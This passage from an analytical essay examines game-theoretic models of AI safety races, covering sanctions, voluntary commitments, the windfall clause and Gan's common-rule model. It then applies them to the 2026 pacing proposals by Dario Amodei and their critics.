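A regulator who doesn't know how companies make decisions could set the charge high enough to make safety the dominant strategy. At p = 0.6, that charge is almost four times as high as the one needed for companies that imitate others.

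The charge per Unsafe round needed to cancel the gain from unsafe play can be much smaller when rivals retaliate. At p = 0.6, a company that plays Unsafe in the first round and then copies its rival gains about 43 against an Always Safe rival. It plays Unsafe only once, so the charge would have to be about 43. Against a Conditionally Safe rival, the same plan gains less than 3 over an average of nearly five Unsafe rounds, so a charge of about 0.6 per round would be enough.

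### Sanctions and rewards between developers

Companies might also penalise or reward each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds these possibilities to the same close race, with its unsafe speed of 1.5 and its population of 100 imitators. A sanctioning developer always works safely. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, it slows the rival down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but loses some of its own speed. A rewarding developer gives up some speed to help a safe rival move faster.

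Without sanctions, imitation favours safety only above a risk of 0.778. Suppose that a sanction slows the sanctioner as much as the target. If it removes three quarters of an unsafe rival's speed, sanctioning developers have the advantage over unsafe ones above a risk of about 0.56. If it stops the rival completely, they have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, which starts at a risk of 0.333. The sanctioner stops too, but it would have lost the race anyway. Safe developers that never sanction can later drift into the population, and unsafe ones can then exploit them, so the population may cycle between these strategies.

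Han and colleagues find that strong sanctions that place little burden on whoever imposes them also reduce unsafe work in the innovation zone, where developers would earn more if they all took risks. They call this drawback over-regulation.

Their payoffs show that this result mostly doesn't depend on imitation. If a sanction slows the sanctioner by 0.3 steps per round and its unsafe rival by a full step, then after the first round the sanctioner moves at 0.7 steps per round and the rival at 0.5. The sanctioner wins the whole prize and averages about 72 per round. If it were unsafe too, it would average 77(1 − p), where p is the risk. Sanctioning is therefore the better response to an unsafe rival when the risk is above about 0.07, and being unsafe against a sanctioner loses the race. Between 0.07 and 0.33, the only Nash equilibrium without random choices is for both developers to be sanctioners,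 even though both would earn more if both were unsafe. Below 0.07, it is also an equilibrium for both to be unsafe, so the result depends on imitation only in this range, to select between the two equilibria.

A sanction this effective also helps whoever imposes it to win. Han and colleagues acknowledge that companies may slow their rivals for bad reasons, for instance with cyberattacks, but their model lets only safe developers impose sanctions.

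The method matters much more for sanctions that also slow the sanctioner. If a sanction slows both developers by a full step, the sanctioner stops and its rival continues at a speed of 0.5. Mutual safety backed by this threat is a Nash equilibrium when the risk is at least about 0.06, but imitation favours sanctioners over unsafe developers only when the risk is above about 0.62. Subgame-perfect reasoning also casts doubt on the threat, because a sanctioner would rather not carry it out against a rival that will stay unsafe regardless. Sanctioning that rival loses it 1 a round, whereas working safely and leaving the rival alone would earn it 0.6.

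Rewards don't cause over-regulation, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when nobody knows the level of risk. But this advice depends heavily on the assumption that developers imitate each other. A safe developer that accepts rewards and gives none never does worse than one that also gives them, and no Nash equilibrium without random choices includes a developer that gives rewards. In the imitation model, rewarders appear at random, sometimes displace unsafe developers, and then give way to safe developers that reward nobody. Rewarders help only as a step between unsafe and safe developers, so the benefit of rewards between rivals is an artifact of the method. A government reward would be different, because it would change the developers' payoffs without requiring any of them to reward a rival.

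### Agreements that companies can refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a scheme meant to keep the benefits of sanctions without the over-regulation. Before each race, two developers can commit to working safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and only a developer that signs and then cheats can be punished, either by its rival or by an institution. The model includes honest signers, signers who cheat, and developers that refuse to sign and openly work unsafely. Some honest signers punish cheats, and others leave the punishment to someone else.

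Open risk-takers dominate at low risk, signers who punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that are safe without signing anything dominate at higher risks. The pattern is similar whether a sanction sets the punisher back 0.3 of a step or a full step, though cheats sometimes survive when it is a full step. The pattern also holds for selection intensities from 0.1 to 10.

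This result depends less on the method than the earlier ones do. Two signers who punish cheats each earn 51 a round, before the small cost of making the agreement. If either developer refuses to sign, both work unsafely and earn 77(1 − p). A signer therefore never works safely while its rival openly takes risks, so a developer can sign without trusting its rival. When the risk p is above about 0.34, signing is at least as good as refusing, and better if the rival signs. Mutual refusal is still a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one, and imitators move away from it once some of them start signing.

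Punishment is still necessary, because without it a developer that signed and then cheated an honest rival would earn about 61 a round at p = 0.6.

Both studies measure outcomes only by what developers earn, so they count risk-taking at p = 0.2 as beneficial. If a setback also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, mutual safety would be better, and what the studies call over-regulation would be good policy. The right to refuse an agreement is also less attractive when a disaster harms everyone, because a company that refuses then endangers those that sign.

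### Pledging the prize away

The windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits, changes what companies compete for. Bova and colleagues add it to Armstrong and colleagues' model and solve for Nash equilibrium, assuming the clause takes effect only if every firm signs. The clause's effect depends on how much firms dislike giving the money away, a parameter called donation enmity. At 0, a firm values donating the money as much as keeping it, and at 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

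In the main example, two firms have an enmity of 0.5, the maximum capability is 2, and capabilities become public after the firms have decided whether to sign. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23 percent and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. If both firms pledge everything, neither has a reason to cut safety, and each gets 1 minus its donation enmity. Signing is therefore worthwhile if donation enmity is below 0.42. In a more dangerous race, with full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the limit rises to 0.83 because firms expect a much lower payoff without a clause.

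Firms that already know who is ahead can often agree on a smaller pledge. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's advantage is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If donation enmity is 0.3, a pledge of 68 percent would lead it to choose complete safety. Its expected payoff would double to 0.80, and the runner-up's would rise from 0.20 to 0.64. A leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety without a pledge would gain nothing from signing one.

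Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to leave the clause after learning each other's capabilities. Getting the winner to pay is a harder problem, because their Nash analysis treats the pledge as binding. If the winner could break the pledge, it would keep the money in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and rivals who foresaw this would race as though there were no clause. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The clause therefore depends on courts still being able to enforce it against a very rich company.

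### Gan's common rule and the White House Accord

Gan also uses Nash equilibrium, with each lab's research share fixed throughout the takeoff. The takeoff is the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The common rule is the single share that would maximise the labs' combined payoff.

Labs exceed the rule because they compete for a commercial prize that is the same size whoever wins, and because each counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds. Gan separates the effects of these two causes by removing them one at a time.

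| Three labs | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose to race at the scenario's speed. The 69 months is a result of the model.

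Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. Neither figure alone measures the contest's importance, because the contest and the hazard that labs ignore reinforce each other. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal.

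The number of labs has a large effect. Two labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into research and take about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe.

The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because it requires safety controls and audits but leaves each lab free to choose its speed. The audits could still reduce risk if they led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 54 percent, and it would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising the share they spend on research to 75 percent.

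Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, and this conclusion does depend on how the labs play. In Gan's baseline, a lab under the common rule has an expected payoff of about 1.59, where 1 is the value of a surviving lab without the prize. If it alone resumed racing and the others didn't react, it would get about 2.24. If the others matched it from the start, each lab would get about 0.48. Labs that choose once would therefore break the pledge, but labs that could quickly see and respond to a rival's acceleration would have a strong reason to keep it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibria. The Accord would do little to help labs see a rival's acceleration either, because it doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

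### What the pacing proposals assume about rivals

AI executives have described their situation in the terms these models use. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July on OpenAI staff who wanted labs to coordinate. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Such a statement could itself slow the race in a stag hunt, by making each lab more confident that the others will slow down too, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

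Dario Amodei's proposals rest on different assumptions about rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among democracies, and then with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI.

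**Leading by example.** Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy responsible practices that win staff and customers. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This approach assumes that companies imitate each other. They should copy practices that benefit the company that adopts them, but they would not copy one that made its adopters lose the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to stay in front, which leads others to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leader has more influence over the rest.

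Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. They could limit how long a company can accelerate unnoticed, but only if their findings reach rivals or governments that will act on them. They would do little in Gan's model, where labs set their speed only once.

**Waiting periods.** Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh reported in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A legal wait requires the least from rivals because they only have to obey it. Five waits of 75 days would add about a year. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than a year cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, though that rule slows research throughout instead of interrupting it. A lab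 could still improve its odds by secretly breaking the rule, so a legal wait also requires inspections.

When Anthropic delays, it assumes either that rivals will follow or that a small sacrifice is worth making alone. In Gan's contest, a lab that arrived 14 days after two rivals that were level with each other would have a 32.6 percent chance of the prize instead of 33.3 percent. Arriving six weeks late would reduce it to 31.1 percent. Short delays therefore lower a lab's chance of winning only slightly, but they also do little about the danger from other labs.

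Amodei suggests giving governments the power to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). This power deters a company only if the company believes that the government would use it, even against a national champion with a foreign rival close behind. One-shot Nash analysis can't determine whether that threat is credible.

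The 1,376 signatories of the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for less, namely "the option to buy time" (Deseret News, 2026). Preparing that option doesn't require trusting a rival, but using it would.

### The critics' case

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, a White House adviser, asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. Gan's results partly support Sacks's challenge. If one of three labs slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would slow somewhat too, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. The lab would give up about a fifth of its expected payoff, but a company that cared about people outside the industry might accept that loss.

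But this is only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Anthropic had argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating wider deliberation. Downes (2026) repeats that remark in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier* and doubts that Amodei's measures address the danger. Companies need no permission to slow down alone, but Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support.

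Sacks also calls the November plan regulatory capture, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want to block new competitors. Race models can't rule out that motive. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, so a rule that kept competitors out could make the race safer and the remaining companies richer. Gan leaves customers' losses out of the labs' payoffs, so the model can't show whether the public would gain overall.

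Critics can also point to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. This suggests that the September statements were not enough by themselves, but it doesn't show that Amodei's appeals are insincere. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would race while asking for a rule to stop everyone, and so would a lab in a stag hunt that doubted its rivals.

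The hardest assumption is about rivals that American law wouldn't bind. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down regardless of what its rival does only if the hazard is high. At intermediate hazards, it slows down only if it expects the rival to follow. Whether democracies should pace AI development on their own therefore depends on how dangerous they think the technology is, how large their lead is, and whether China would respond to their restraint.
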